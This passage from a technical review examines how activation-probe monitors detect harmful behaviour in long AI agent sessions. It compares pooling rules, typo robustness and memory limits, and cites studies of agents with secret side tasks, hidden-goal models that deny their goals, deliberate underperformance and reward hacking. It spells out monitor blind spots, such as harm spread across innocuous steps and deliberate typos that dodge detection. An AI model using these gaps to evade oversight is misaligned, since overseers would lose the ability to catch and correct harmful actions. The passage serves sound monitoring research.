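The first two rows of the table are the best evidence that the mean diluted the signal. Both probes learned their token scores the same way, from short prompts with the mean. Changing only the pooling reduced the misses from 99.13% to 1.73%. With the new pooling, the probe flagged 98% of the harmful long prompts and 14% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't simply flagging everything. The scores for individual tokens must therefore have contained a strong signal that the mean diluted. With attention pooling, switching to the maximum likewise reduced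 the misses from 87.88% to zero.

The 43.97% false alarm rate that came with that switch partly reflects the threshold. The highest of 900,000 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 1,000, so a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. Kramár and colleagues also set the thresholds using a smaller penalty for misses, which made the thresholds higher. The maximum-based probe's false alarms on long prompts then fell to 3.82%, and it missed only 2.16% of long attacks. But its misses on short attacks rose from 8% to 24%, because the same threshold applied to all lengths. A threshold that rises with length might avoid this. It probably wouldn't have fixed the mean probe, which missed every long attack under the stricter settings.

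These results also show that tokens do not raise false alarms independently. The maximum-based probe raised false alarms on 1.88% of short harmless prompts. If those prompts had at most 10,000 tokens and every token had the same independent chance of raising an alarm, the false-alarm rate at 900,000 tokens would be at least 82%. The actual rate was about half that. Some kinds of text probably produce many high scores together while others produce none, although the added code may also have been less suspicious than the users' requests.

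The probe trained on long prompts complicates the conclusion that attention pooling was at fault. It used the same formula as the probe that missed 87.88%, yet it missed only 1.34%, with 1.17% false alarms. Attention pooling can therefore work over 900,000 tokens if the probe learns to give harmful tokens a large enough advantage, which the probe trained on short prompts had not learned to do. Training on long prompts may also have improved the token scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling as cleanly as the first two rows do. Either way, the model's activations contained the signal, and most of the failure came from applying weights learned on short texts to long ones.

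Training on long prompts took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. In a model with a width of 5,120, one layer's activations for a single 900,000-token prompt take up about 9 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The researchers couldn't fit the whole training set in their processors' memory, so they had to move data in and out during training. Rolling windows gave similar results on long prompts without these extra demands.

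### Harm that arrives in one piece

Each of these long prompts contained the complete harmful request in a few sentences. Someone reading only those sentences would recognise the attack, and ten consecutive tokens could be enough for the probe. The study shows that a monitor can find a complete harmful passage among 900,000 tokens. It doesn't test whether a monitor can detect harm whose evidence is spread thinly over the text.

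The best pooling rule could be quite different when signs of harm are weak and spread across the text. Suppose a harmful plan raises every token's score by 0.05, while random variation from token to token has a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is independent, the mean over 900,000 tokens varies by only about 0.001, so a rise of 0.05 is easy to detect. The mean over 10 tokens varies by about 0.32, so the same rise is too small to stand out. Real texts differ in their average scores for many harmless reasons, so the mean wouldn't do nearly this well in practice. Still, replacing the mean with a maximum makes a monitor more sensitive to short passages but less sensitive to weak, widespread signs.

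Neither rule suits evidence in a few separate places well, such as the three copies of customer data. The mean dilutes the three scores, and the maximum uses only the highest one. A monitor that used both rules would still add up or compare separate scores without checking whether the steps belong together.

### Ordinary typos can mislead a single-position probe

Reading only the last token avoids dilution in the probe, but makes the verdict depend heavily on the text just before that token. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested this in *Latent Undertow* with probes that detect malicious requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They made about three small changes to each message, mostly near the end, such as replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or a question mark with a full stop. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the last-token probe then detected 85.4% of malicious requests, down from 97.4%. Detection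 fell just as much with a larger, non-linear probe at the same position, so the probe's position caused the drop rather than its simplicity.

A single typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. Within about ten tokens, the change fell below 15% of its original size. Typos near the end of the message therefore do the most damage to a last-token probe. David and colleagues compared this with the effect of typos spread over the whole message, changing a letter in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell at a false alarm rate of 1%.

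| Probe | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Pooling over many positions almost removes the effect of a few typos in one place, because most of the activations stay the same. It helps less when typos are everywhere. In that case, averaging over all tokens did worse than using the last token alone, probably because the mean gives damaged tokens the same weight as the rest. Attention pooling and max pooling can still use the tokens that give a clear signal. Few people make a typo in every second word, but someone could do so deliberately to avoid detection.

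Unfamiliar data may be a bigger problem than typos. The probes averaged only 78% to 82% accuracy on a dataset left out of training, even without typos.

They also kept the last-token probe but added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message. They trained the probe to read the activation at the end of this text, then removed the text from the model's cache so that it wouldn't affect the answer. With this change, typos near the end of the message reduced detection by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points when the original probe was trained on messages with typos.

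A similar fix might help a monitor that reads an agent's activations after each tool result, since tool results can end in a stray bracket or a broken log line. But the extra text only moves the reading away from whatever disturbed the last few tokens, so it doesn't help if the evidence of harm never reached the activations at the end of a long session.

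## Which behaviours spread over many steps could a monitor miss?

Sometimes harm comes from how several steps fit together rather than from any one passage. A monitor can detect this kind of harm only if its pooling can combine the steps or the model has already combined them.

### What a pooled probe computes

With attention pooling, a probe's score for a whole text is a ratio of two sums over tokens. The mean is the same ratio with equal weights. A probe with ten attention heads, like those of Kramár and colleagues, therefore reduces an entire session to 20 totals and computes its verdict from them. All such probes have the form

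$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

where $\phi$ turns each activation into a short list of numbers and $\rho$ turns the totals into a verdict. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, call this a sum-decomposition.

In theory, even one total can be enough. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur et al., 2017) proves that if the possible items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every function that ignores the order of its items has this form. One proof gives item number *c* the value $4^{-c}$. A set with items 1 and 3 then has the total 0.101 in base 4. Since the set's items can be read from the digits of its total, $\rho$ can be chosen to map each total to the correct output.

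No real probe could work this way, because the total would need about 256,000 binary digits for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Wagstaff and colleagues also object that such a $\phi$ gives very different values to almost identical inputs, which a neural network cannot do. They proved that if $\phi$ and $\rho$ are continuous and the items are real numbers, representing every function of up to *M* items that ignores their order takes exactly *M* totals.

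*M* totals are enough because the sums of $x, x^2, \dots, x^M$ determine all *M* numbers. For example, two numbers that add up to 5 and whose squares add up to 13 must be 2 and 3. The proof that fewer aren't enough uses the maximum. If one can compute the largest number from the totals, one can subtract its contribution, find the next largest from what remains, and continue until the whole set is known. But no continuous function can map every set of *M* numbers to fewer than *M* totals without giving two different sets the same totals.

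By this standard, a session of 200,000 tokens would need 200,000 totals, even if each activation were a single number. However, the theorem covers every possible function, while a monitor needs to compute only one, and some functions need few totals. The mean, for example, needs only a sum and a count. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to find the median, the networks reached their best accuracy with fewer totals than items, because they only had to estimate the median on data like their training data. The number of totals they needed still grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set.

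### Two harmless steps that match

In a variant of the billing trace, the agent makes one of the two folders public at token 60,000 so that a website can show the images in it. At token 140,000, it backs up the customer table to one of the folders. Each step is routine, but the data leaks if both steps use the same folder.

Assume for now that each activation describes only its own step. Let $a_N$ and $a_S$ be the amounts that opening the north and south folders to the public adds to a probe's total, and let $c_N$ and $c_S$ be the amounts that copying to each folder adds.

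| | Copies to north | Copies to south |
|---|---|---|
| Opens north | $a_N + c_N$ (leak) | $a_N + c_S$ |
| Opens south | $a_S + c_N$ | $a_S + c_S$ (leak) |

The two leaks have the same average total as the two harmless sessions, so no threshold can separate the leaks from the harmless sessions, just as with two facts stored in a single activation. This is true no matter how elaborate the network that computes the four numbers is. A single attention head has the same problem, because its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ exactly when the sum $\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}(s_j - \tau)$ is greater than zero, which is again a comparison of one sum with a fixed number.

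A more flexible $\rho$ solves this small case. If the folders are numbered, and opening folder *i* adds *i* to the total while copying to it subtracts *i*, then the total is zero exactly when the folders match, and $\rho$ can test for zero. Two attention heads could do something similar. Each can compute a smooth step function of the difference between the two folder numbers, and subtracting one function from the other leaves a peak where the difference is zero.

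The trick fails with more folders, because opening folders 1 and 4 and copying to folders 2 and 3 also gives a total of zero, although the folders don't match. More totals help only up to a point. A ten-head probe has 20 totals of 32 bits each, or 640 bits. If each of 641 folders may or may not be public, there are 2^641 combinations of public folders but at most 2^640 sets of totals, so two different combinations must produce the same totals. If the agent then copies the table to a folder that is public in only one of them, the probe gives the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one. This proof uses the same counting argument as the one for Alice's message, but it assumes that each activation describes only its own step.

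A sum also doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the agent later closes the folder to the public again. "Open, copy, close" leaks the data and "open, close, copy" doesn't, but both give the same totals if each step's activation is the same in both sequences. In that case, more totals or greater precision wouldn't help the monitor tell them apart.

### Sums over pairs

A probe could instead apply $\phi$ to every pair of items and add up the results. *Deep Sets* takes items one at a time, which *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) describes as the simplest case of a broader method called Janossy pooling. In *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, Zweig and Bruna (2022) constructed a function that a single sum over pairs can approximate as closely as desired. They proved that with sums over single items, the error stays above a fixed level unless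 the number of sums grows exponentially with the dimension of the items or the square root of their number, whichever is smaller. This holds however deep the networks before and after the sum are. But the function is artificial, and the theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU.

Experiments also suggest that sums over single items make comparisons hard to learn. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained networks on sets of "treasures", each with a location, a value and a colour. Networks that summed over single items were 96% accurate at finding the difference between the highest and lowest values, but only 21% accurate at naming the colours of the two treasures farthest apart. Networks that summed over pairs were more than 90% accurate at naming those colours. All of these networks had fitted their training examples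 perfectly, so the ones that scored 21% had learned something that didn't carry over to new sets.

Comparing all pairs of tokens in a session of 200,000 would take about 20 billion comparisons. Comparing whole steps would take far fewer, since a session with 300 tool calls has 44,850 pairs of calls and about 4.5 million triples. But the monitor would need a summary of each step that kept the right details, such as the folder's name.

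### When the model has already compared the steps

In a real transformer, the activations at each step also carry information about earlier steps. At the copy command, an attention head can retrieve the fact that the agent opened south to the public, and later layers can represent the match along a separate direction. A linear probe can then detect the leak from a single activation, and taking the maximum over tokens preserves the signal. This also handles the order of the steps, because the representation can reflect whether the folder is public at the time of the copy.

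Sanford and colleagues used a number-matching task to show that one attention head has enough capacity to match pairs. So whether a simple probe can detect a two-step leak depends largely on whether the model makes the comparison and how it stores the result.

| What the model has done | Where the limit lies | What a remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the match in a readable form | the monitor's pooling or training | labelled examples and pooling that keeps a brief signal |
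| Stored the match in a form the probe can't read | the form of the activation | a non-linear probe, or one on another layer |
| Never compared the steps | the model's capacity, or its lack of any need to compare | a monitor that stores and compares steps, or a way to make the model do so |

If a match between distant steps is readable in the activations and the monitor still misses the leak, the monitor caused the miss. Better pooling recovered the diluted requests in Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, but we are only inferring that it would also recover such a match.

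The activation at the copy command might contain both folder names along separate directions but nothing about whether they match. A linear probe then provably can't detect a match. A non-linear probe could, but it might be comparing the names itself, so its success wouldn't prove that the model had compared them. A monitor only has to detect the match, so it can use the probe in either case. How often language models store matches between distant steps in this form is unknown.

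An agent can carry out each instruction correctly without comparing the steps or representing what they add up to, as with the three separate copies of customer data. Using a larger probe on the same activation doesn't help if information about the other steps never reached that activation.

The theorems give little support for blaming this last case on the transformer's limited capacity. The composition theorem of Peng and colleagues covers only a single layer, and a model with dozens of layers almost certainly has the capacity to compare two folders. If the model doesn't compare them, the more likely reason is that nothing in its task called for it.

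If so, a developer could address this by adding a question about whether any customer data is now public, similar to the fixed text that David and colleagues added after a user's message. The question could prompt the model to retrieve both steps. This might fail in a long session for the same reasons that other retrieval fails, and it would use extra computation every time.

### How many facts can a recurrent probe remember?

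A monitor can also compare the steps itself if it has a memory. The probe on Beam uses a minGRU, a simplified recurrent network from Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* At each token, it updates its memory $h$ by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. The gate $z_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old memory the new value $\tilde h_t$ replaces. Both depend only on the current token's features. This lets developers train the network on all tokens in parallel, but it means that the probe can't use what it already remembers to decide what to store next.

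The memory is still a weighted sum over past tokens, but later gates multiply earlier contributions, so order matters, and this is enough to detect the match. The memory can hold one number for each folder, which is set to 1 when the folder is made public. When the agent copies data to north, the gate keeps north's number and halves south's. If only one folder is public, the two numbers add up to 1 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. But if south is the public folder, each copy to north halves its number again. After two of them, a copy to south would score only 0.25, and the monitor would miss it.

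Long gaps between steps also make a behaviour harder to detect. To keep half of a stored value for 80,000 tokens, the probe's gate has to average less than about 0.0009%. This is possible, but the probe has to learn to keep the gate that small through everything the agent does between the steps.

The memory's size sets a firmer limit. Sanford and colleagues' bound implies that a fixed-size memory needs at least one bit for each earlier item that later items can refer to. The Beam probe's memory holds 128 numbers, or 2,048 bits at 16 bits per number, so no training method could make it answer every possible question about more than 2,048 independent yes-or-no facts. Rereading the trace a fixed number of times doesn't remove the limit, since the required memory still grows in proportion to the number of items.

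A session of 200,000 tokens contains far more than 2,048 facts, but few of them matter for safety. A list of public folders and sensitive files might easily fit in the probe's memory. Choosing what to keep is harder, as it is for a recurrent layer. The Beam probe also compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 before passing it to its memory. Developers train that compression to recognise cyber misuse, so it may well drop the name of a folder that looks harmless at the time.

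A probe with ordinary attention over all earlier tokens would avoid the fixed memory, but at 64 features per token it would have to store 12.8 million numbers for 200,000 tokens. Alfano and colleagues tested such a probe against several alternatives. The scores below cover only false alarm rates up to 10%. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Probe | Harmful passages | Whole traces |
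|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Each token separately | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention with fixed queries | 0.786 | 0.930 |

Memory helped probes locate harmful passages, but a probe that read each token separately was nearly as good at flagging whole traces. A single activation was therefore probably enough to reveal the harm in most of these traces. The labels took the preceding conversation into account, so some passages may have been harmful only because of earlier steps. Those passages weren't scored separately, so the comparison can't show how well any of the probes handles harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

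A direct test would use sets of four long traces like those in the folder example, identical except for which folder the agent opens and which it copies to. Researchers could train linear and non-linear probes on the activations at the copy command and test them on new folder names. If a linear probe succeeded, the match would be linearly readable. If only a non-linear probe succeeded, the activations would contain the folder names, but in a form that a linear probe can't use to detect the match. If every probe failed at every layer, information about the earlier step had probably not reached the copy command, and researchers could add a question to test whether the model can retrieve it when asked. Nobody seems to have published such a test on agent traces, so we don't know how common each case is.

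## How well do activation monitors work on long agent sessions?

Several studies from 2026 ran probes on complete agent traces, some more than 200,000 tokens long. Their results help separate failures that come with length from those that come from training data.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe is Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe on Beam. At every token, it compresses one layer's activation, updates its small memory and outputs a harm score. Its training set has 52,387 conversations totaling 2.1 billion tokens. Just over half are deployment data, about a third are synthetic sessions in which one AI agent plays the user of another, and the rest come from outside vendors. The median conversation has 18,600 tokens and the longest has 221,000.

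A language model split each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model judge then worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point. If the judge was uncertain and the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabelled. This gave 1.04 million labelled chunks, of which 22% were harmful.

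For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to text monitors, including one built on Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI. This monitor read each finished chunk together with the earlier conversation and rated the chunk's harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, then tested the monitors on 6,282 new traces.

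| Share flagged | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The 20-point lead on harmful chunks overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. It is still better at locating harm after allowing for those extra false alarms: on the score that covers false alarm rates up to 10%, the probe got 0.884 for chunks and Kimi K3 got 0.781. The two were almost equal at flagging whole traces at this threshold. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless traces, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

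The probe also had an advantage over Kimi K3. It was trained on a million labels produced the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. On a separate benchmark of single requests, all three text monitors in the study did slightly better than the probe at low false alarm rates.

In another test, the researchers replayed 1,282 recorded attacks in which an outside red-teaming agent had obtained harmful help from Beam. The probe flagged 93% of them by the end of Beam's reply, and nearly all of those before the answer began. But the attacking agent had received no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

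### Chunk labels find the place, trace labels find the session

During training, the probe's error on a chunk *c* is a weighted average of its errors at the chunk's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{t \in c} \alpha_t\, \ell(s_t, y_c), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_{i \in c} e^{s_i/\eta}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the probe's raw score at token *t*, $y_c$ is the chunk's label, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. Iris uses $\eta = 0.1$, so a token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. The highest-scoring tokens therefore dominate the loss, which trains the probe to give at least one token a high score in a harmful chunk and none in a harmless chunk.

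Alfano and colleagues also trained three pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per trace, with the weights spread over all the trace's tokens. The table shows one pair, again using the score for false alarm rates up to 10%. The other two had the same pattern.

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance | Whole traces |
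|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per trace | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The formula suggests why. If a whole trace is labelled "harmful", one high score is enough to match the label, and training doesn't penalise high scores on the trace's harmless chunks. A recurrent probe's score can therefore rise at the first suspicious token and stay high until the end. This works well for flagging whole traces because the test uses each trace's highest score. With chunk labels, the score has to fall again when the agent refuses or returns to harmless work, which probably makes the probe slightly less sensitive to the trace as a whole.

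In the billing trace, a probe trained on trace labels might flag the session correctly without identifying the copy command as the problem. To stop the command, a developer needs chunk labels, but trace labels may be better for choosing which finished sessions to review.

Even with chunk labels, Iris's score often stays high around harmful material. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful traces, but only 0.8% of those in harmless traces. Some of the flagged chunks may be mislabeled, because many of them looked harmful when the researchers read them.

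The probe raised its first alarm during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful traces, before it in 10%, and after it in 28%. It never raised an alarm in the remaining 6%. If the first harmful chunk contains an irreversible action, a later alarm can help an investigator but can't prevent the damage.

### Asking the agent what it has done

A monitor can also prompt the model to retrieve earlier steps by asking it a question. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested this in *Telling FIBS* (2026) on agents that secretly pursued a second task. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", once with the answer "No" supplied and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

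The probe reads activations at six layers, only on the tokens of the question and answer. Anything it detects about the session must have reached those tokens through attention heads. The method therefore depends on how well the model retrieves its own earlier actions, and it did much worse on the smallest models.

The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should know to be false. Most of these statements contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. Few of the transcripts resembled agent sessions, but the researchers tested the probes on 700 sessions from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, two collections of tasks for studying sabotage by agents.

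The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. The best text monitors, which could not see the agents' written reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1% per step, where the best probe for the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

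These figures count every step after the start of the secret task as harmful, even if the agent has gone back to its proper work. The high scores therefore suggest that the model can often retrieve an earlier misdeed when asked. They don't show that it can recognise harm that arises from a combination of individually harmless steps, because the agents were explicitly told to carry out the secret task. An agent that leaks customer data by accident could honestly answer "No", and a probe for conscious falsehoods should then not flag that answer.

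The wording of the question also mattered more in long sessions. On BashArena, general questions led to false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked directly about "a hidden side task". A developer who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect may not be able to ask such a specific question.

### Does the probe read the situation or the coming action?

An alarm is more useful before a harmful action than after it, but the activations may show only that the agent is in a risky situation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested early warning on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool result contains planted instructions. After the agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, read the result, a probe used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions.

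Each case had ten attempts. The agent carried out the planted instructions at least once in 38 cases, and in 31 of those it did so in some attempts but not others. Similar situations led to different outcomes partly because the model chooses its tokens with some randomness. A probe that recognises planted instructions would flag an attempt whether or not the agent carried them out.

The activations added little to what a monitor could learn from the visible text. For whole cases, the main activation probe had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.786 for a monitor that used the text and task information. A monitor that combined activations with the text and task information detected no more cases than the text-based one. Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of everything the model has read. It can make information about the next action easier to extract, but it can't contain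 information that the full input lacks.

Activations were more useful in two of Gao's other tests. Adding them to a simple word-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64% at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. They also helped predict whether a model would refuse a request. The AgentDojo result comes from one small model and 82 cases, so it doesn't show that early warning is impossible.

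The sabotage tests of Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address the same concern. The agent has its secret instructions from the start, but its steps count as harmless until it begins the secret task. A probe that detected only the instructions would raise false alarms on those early steps. But it would correctly raise no alarm in sessions without secret instructions, so a high AUROC alone doesn't prove that the probe detects the secret task itself.

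The same study tested models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. True and false denials can be worded identically, in which case a text monitor can't tell them apart. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting. The new probes distinguished true from false denials with an AUROC above 90% for five of eight models and above 80% for two more.

For the last model, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the AUROC was only 63%. It rose to 93% when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model didn't represent itself as having the goal until the example was in its context. A probe can't detect a belief that isn't active at the tokens it reads, even if the model's weights would produce the behaviour later.

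Cheating on a task may be easier to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task as intended. The researchers compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction associated with cheating. Internet passages about cheating on speed tests also activated this direction strongly.

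Measured rates of reward hacking ranged from 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The category is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. Probes caught some cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning missed. A plan to cheat can show up at a few tokens, so probes can catch it without the model having to connect distant steps.

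### From a good score to a usable alarm

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold a developer needs. Suppose 5 out of 100 harmless sessions score higher than every harmful one, and the other 95 score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 95%, but any threshold that flags fewer than five harmless sessions misses all the harmful ones.

Gao found a real case of this on AgentDojo. A probe that used the mean activation had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts. But at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instructions.

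False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a session, as they do over tokens. If a session has 300 independent tool calls, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per step would flag 95% of harmless sessions. Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure could be anywhere between 1% and 100%. The 1% false alarm rate in the sabotage study is per step. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set their thresholds on the same steps they used to measure detection, so they didn't have to find a threshold that works on new data. They note that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

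A developer therefore needs to set the threshold with whole harmless sessions. The strictest usable choice is the highest score among *m* such sessions. The true false alarm rate will be above a target $\alpha$ only if all *m* sessions happen to miss the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the developer needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

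For 95% confidence, this requires 29 independent sessions for a 10% target, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few for even the 10% target.

Having enough calibration examples doesn't help if they differ from later traffic. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%.

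Iris's thresholds were set using much more data, 3,846 harmless validation traces. Its false alarm rates on the test traces were 0.98% and 5.44%, close to the targets of 1% and 5%. At the 5% setting, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate dataset, SWE-chat. The longest of these sessions has 1.02 million tokens. Ordinary coding was probably easier to recognise as harmless than the test traces, which the researchers describe as challenging. Even at the 0.56% rate, 100,000 such sessions would produce about 560 false alarms.

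The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. In such a system, a false alarm from the probes may result only in some extra computation.

According to Alfano and colleagues, a probe designed by Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI combines fixed-query attention with a decay over time. The decay presumably gives older tokens less weight, which would reduce dilution but could also weaken the signal from an early step. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues at Goodfire have built cyber monitors into the software that runs Kimi K3.

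### Which failures grow with length?

The most direct measurement of how length affects detection comes from Iris's synthetic test data, which has 37,963 chunks from 2,145 traces. Alfano and colleagues grouped the chunks by how many tokens came before them. Both the probes and the text monitors got worse with more preceding text, and Iris remained the best at every length. But only 29 traces reach 128,000 preceding tokens, and the content of chunks differs between lengths, so the researchers warn against attributing the decline to length alone.

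Most of the synthetic harm also begins early. In the test set, the first harmful chunk comes after 8,000 tokens in only 91 of the 1,369 harmful traces from the synthetic campaign and the vendors. A harmful chunk at token 100,000 therefore usually follows an earlier one, and a probe with a memory can keep its score high after the first. In the billing trace, the agent does 140,000 tokens of ordinary work before the copy command. The decline could be larger in cases like that than the measurements show.

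The effect of training data is clearer. Iris scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor traces when trained only on synthetic traces, and 0.836 when trained on a similar number of chunks from mixed sources. The mixed data lowered its score on synthetic traces by only 0.007. A probe without memory, trained on the same mixed data, scored 0.774 on deployment and vendor traces, so changing the source of the data raised the score about twice as much as adding memory.

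Memory also took a lot of training data to become useful. With 10,000 training chunks, the recurrent probe and the one that reads each token separately performed about equally well. The recurrent probe gained more from additional data and was still improving at a million chunks. If memory doesn't help in a small study, the probe may have had too little data to learn what to remember.

This fits the results of Kramár and colleagues, whose probes failed on long prompts mainly because of how they pooled short-context training signals. The failures in all of these experiments can be explained without the transformer's limited capacity. But the experiments don't rule out limited capacity as a cause, because few of their examples require the model to carry a specific innocent-looking fact over a long distance.

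A better test of how session length affects a monitor would place the same harmful action after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of similar harmless work. To test whether a probe detects harm that arises only from a combination of steps, researchers could have a judge label each chunk twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. They could then test the probe separately on the chunks that are harmful only in context, and measure how its miss rate varies with the distance to the earlier step that makes each chunk harmful.

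## Does reading the text or the written reasoning fill the gaps?

If the configuration line never reaches the activations at the copy command, a monitor can still find it in the transcript. The monitor can also read the reasoning that many agents write out before they act.

### The information ceiling

Let *O* be everything the model has read so far, *A* an activation, and *Y* the fact that a monitor should detect. The model computes *A* from *O* by a fixed rule *f*, so, as Gao shows,

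$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

Someone who has the full text can't learn anything more about *Y* from the activation. Any alarm rule $h(A)$ can be written as a rule applied to the text, $h(f(O))$, so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

However, computing $f(O)$ requires running the monitored model. If that model has already computed something useful, such as whether the two folders match, an activation monitor can use the result, while a separate text monitor has to work it out for itself.

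The ceiling also holds only if the text monitor sees everything the model saw. If a developer withholds the system prompt or the written reasoning, the activations can contain facts that are missing from the text the monitor reads. The equation also treats the model's weights as known. If only one of two models has a hidden goal, their activations can differ even when both give identical denials.

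### What the original activations add

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) measured how much worse a monitor performs when it can't read the activations that produced the behaviour. The researchers gave four models stories from an online forum and asked whether the poster was in the wrong. Each prompt included a hint about the answer the user wanted, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers could check the predictions because they had also run each prompt without the hint.

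The monitor was the model itself plus a small set of extra weights, which became active only after the conversation had ended. It could attend to the whole KV cache, so it didn't depend on a choice of layer or a pooling rule. The researchers then trained the same kind of monitor on altered conversations. They paraphrased the story in one version, kept every word but put the conversation into a single message in another, and added a system prompt in a third. Each monitor still had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

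| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Probabilities of the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own report, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

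The monitor scored at most 0.014 higher on the original activations than on the best altered version, so it ranked at most 14 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. A monitor that reads the same words in one message is in effect a text monitor built from the same model. A developer who can rerun the model on the transcript therefore loses little accuracy in this task if the wording stays the same, but paraphrasing lowered the score by 7 to 10 points.

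The original activations helped more in cases where paraphrasing changed the model's unhinted answer. These cases were harder for every monitor, and simply comparing the two answers' probabilities did up to 0.275 worse on them than on the others. The original activations also helped a monitor forecast the effect of a hint the model hadn't yet seen.

All these conversations were short and had only two possible answers. Oldfield and colleagues leave open whether this kind of monitor works better than others on very long contexts. In a session of 200,000 tokens, reusing the original activations also avoids running a model over the whole text again, and a developer may value that saving more than a small gain in accuracy.

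### Text monitors also get worse with length

A text monitor is usually a transformer, so it also relies on attention to find a harmful passage in a long text. The guardrails in the *LongGuard* experiments lost much of their accuracy within 32,768 words. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found the same problem in much stronger models with much longer texts.

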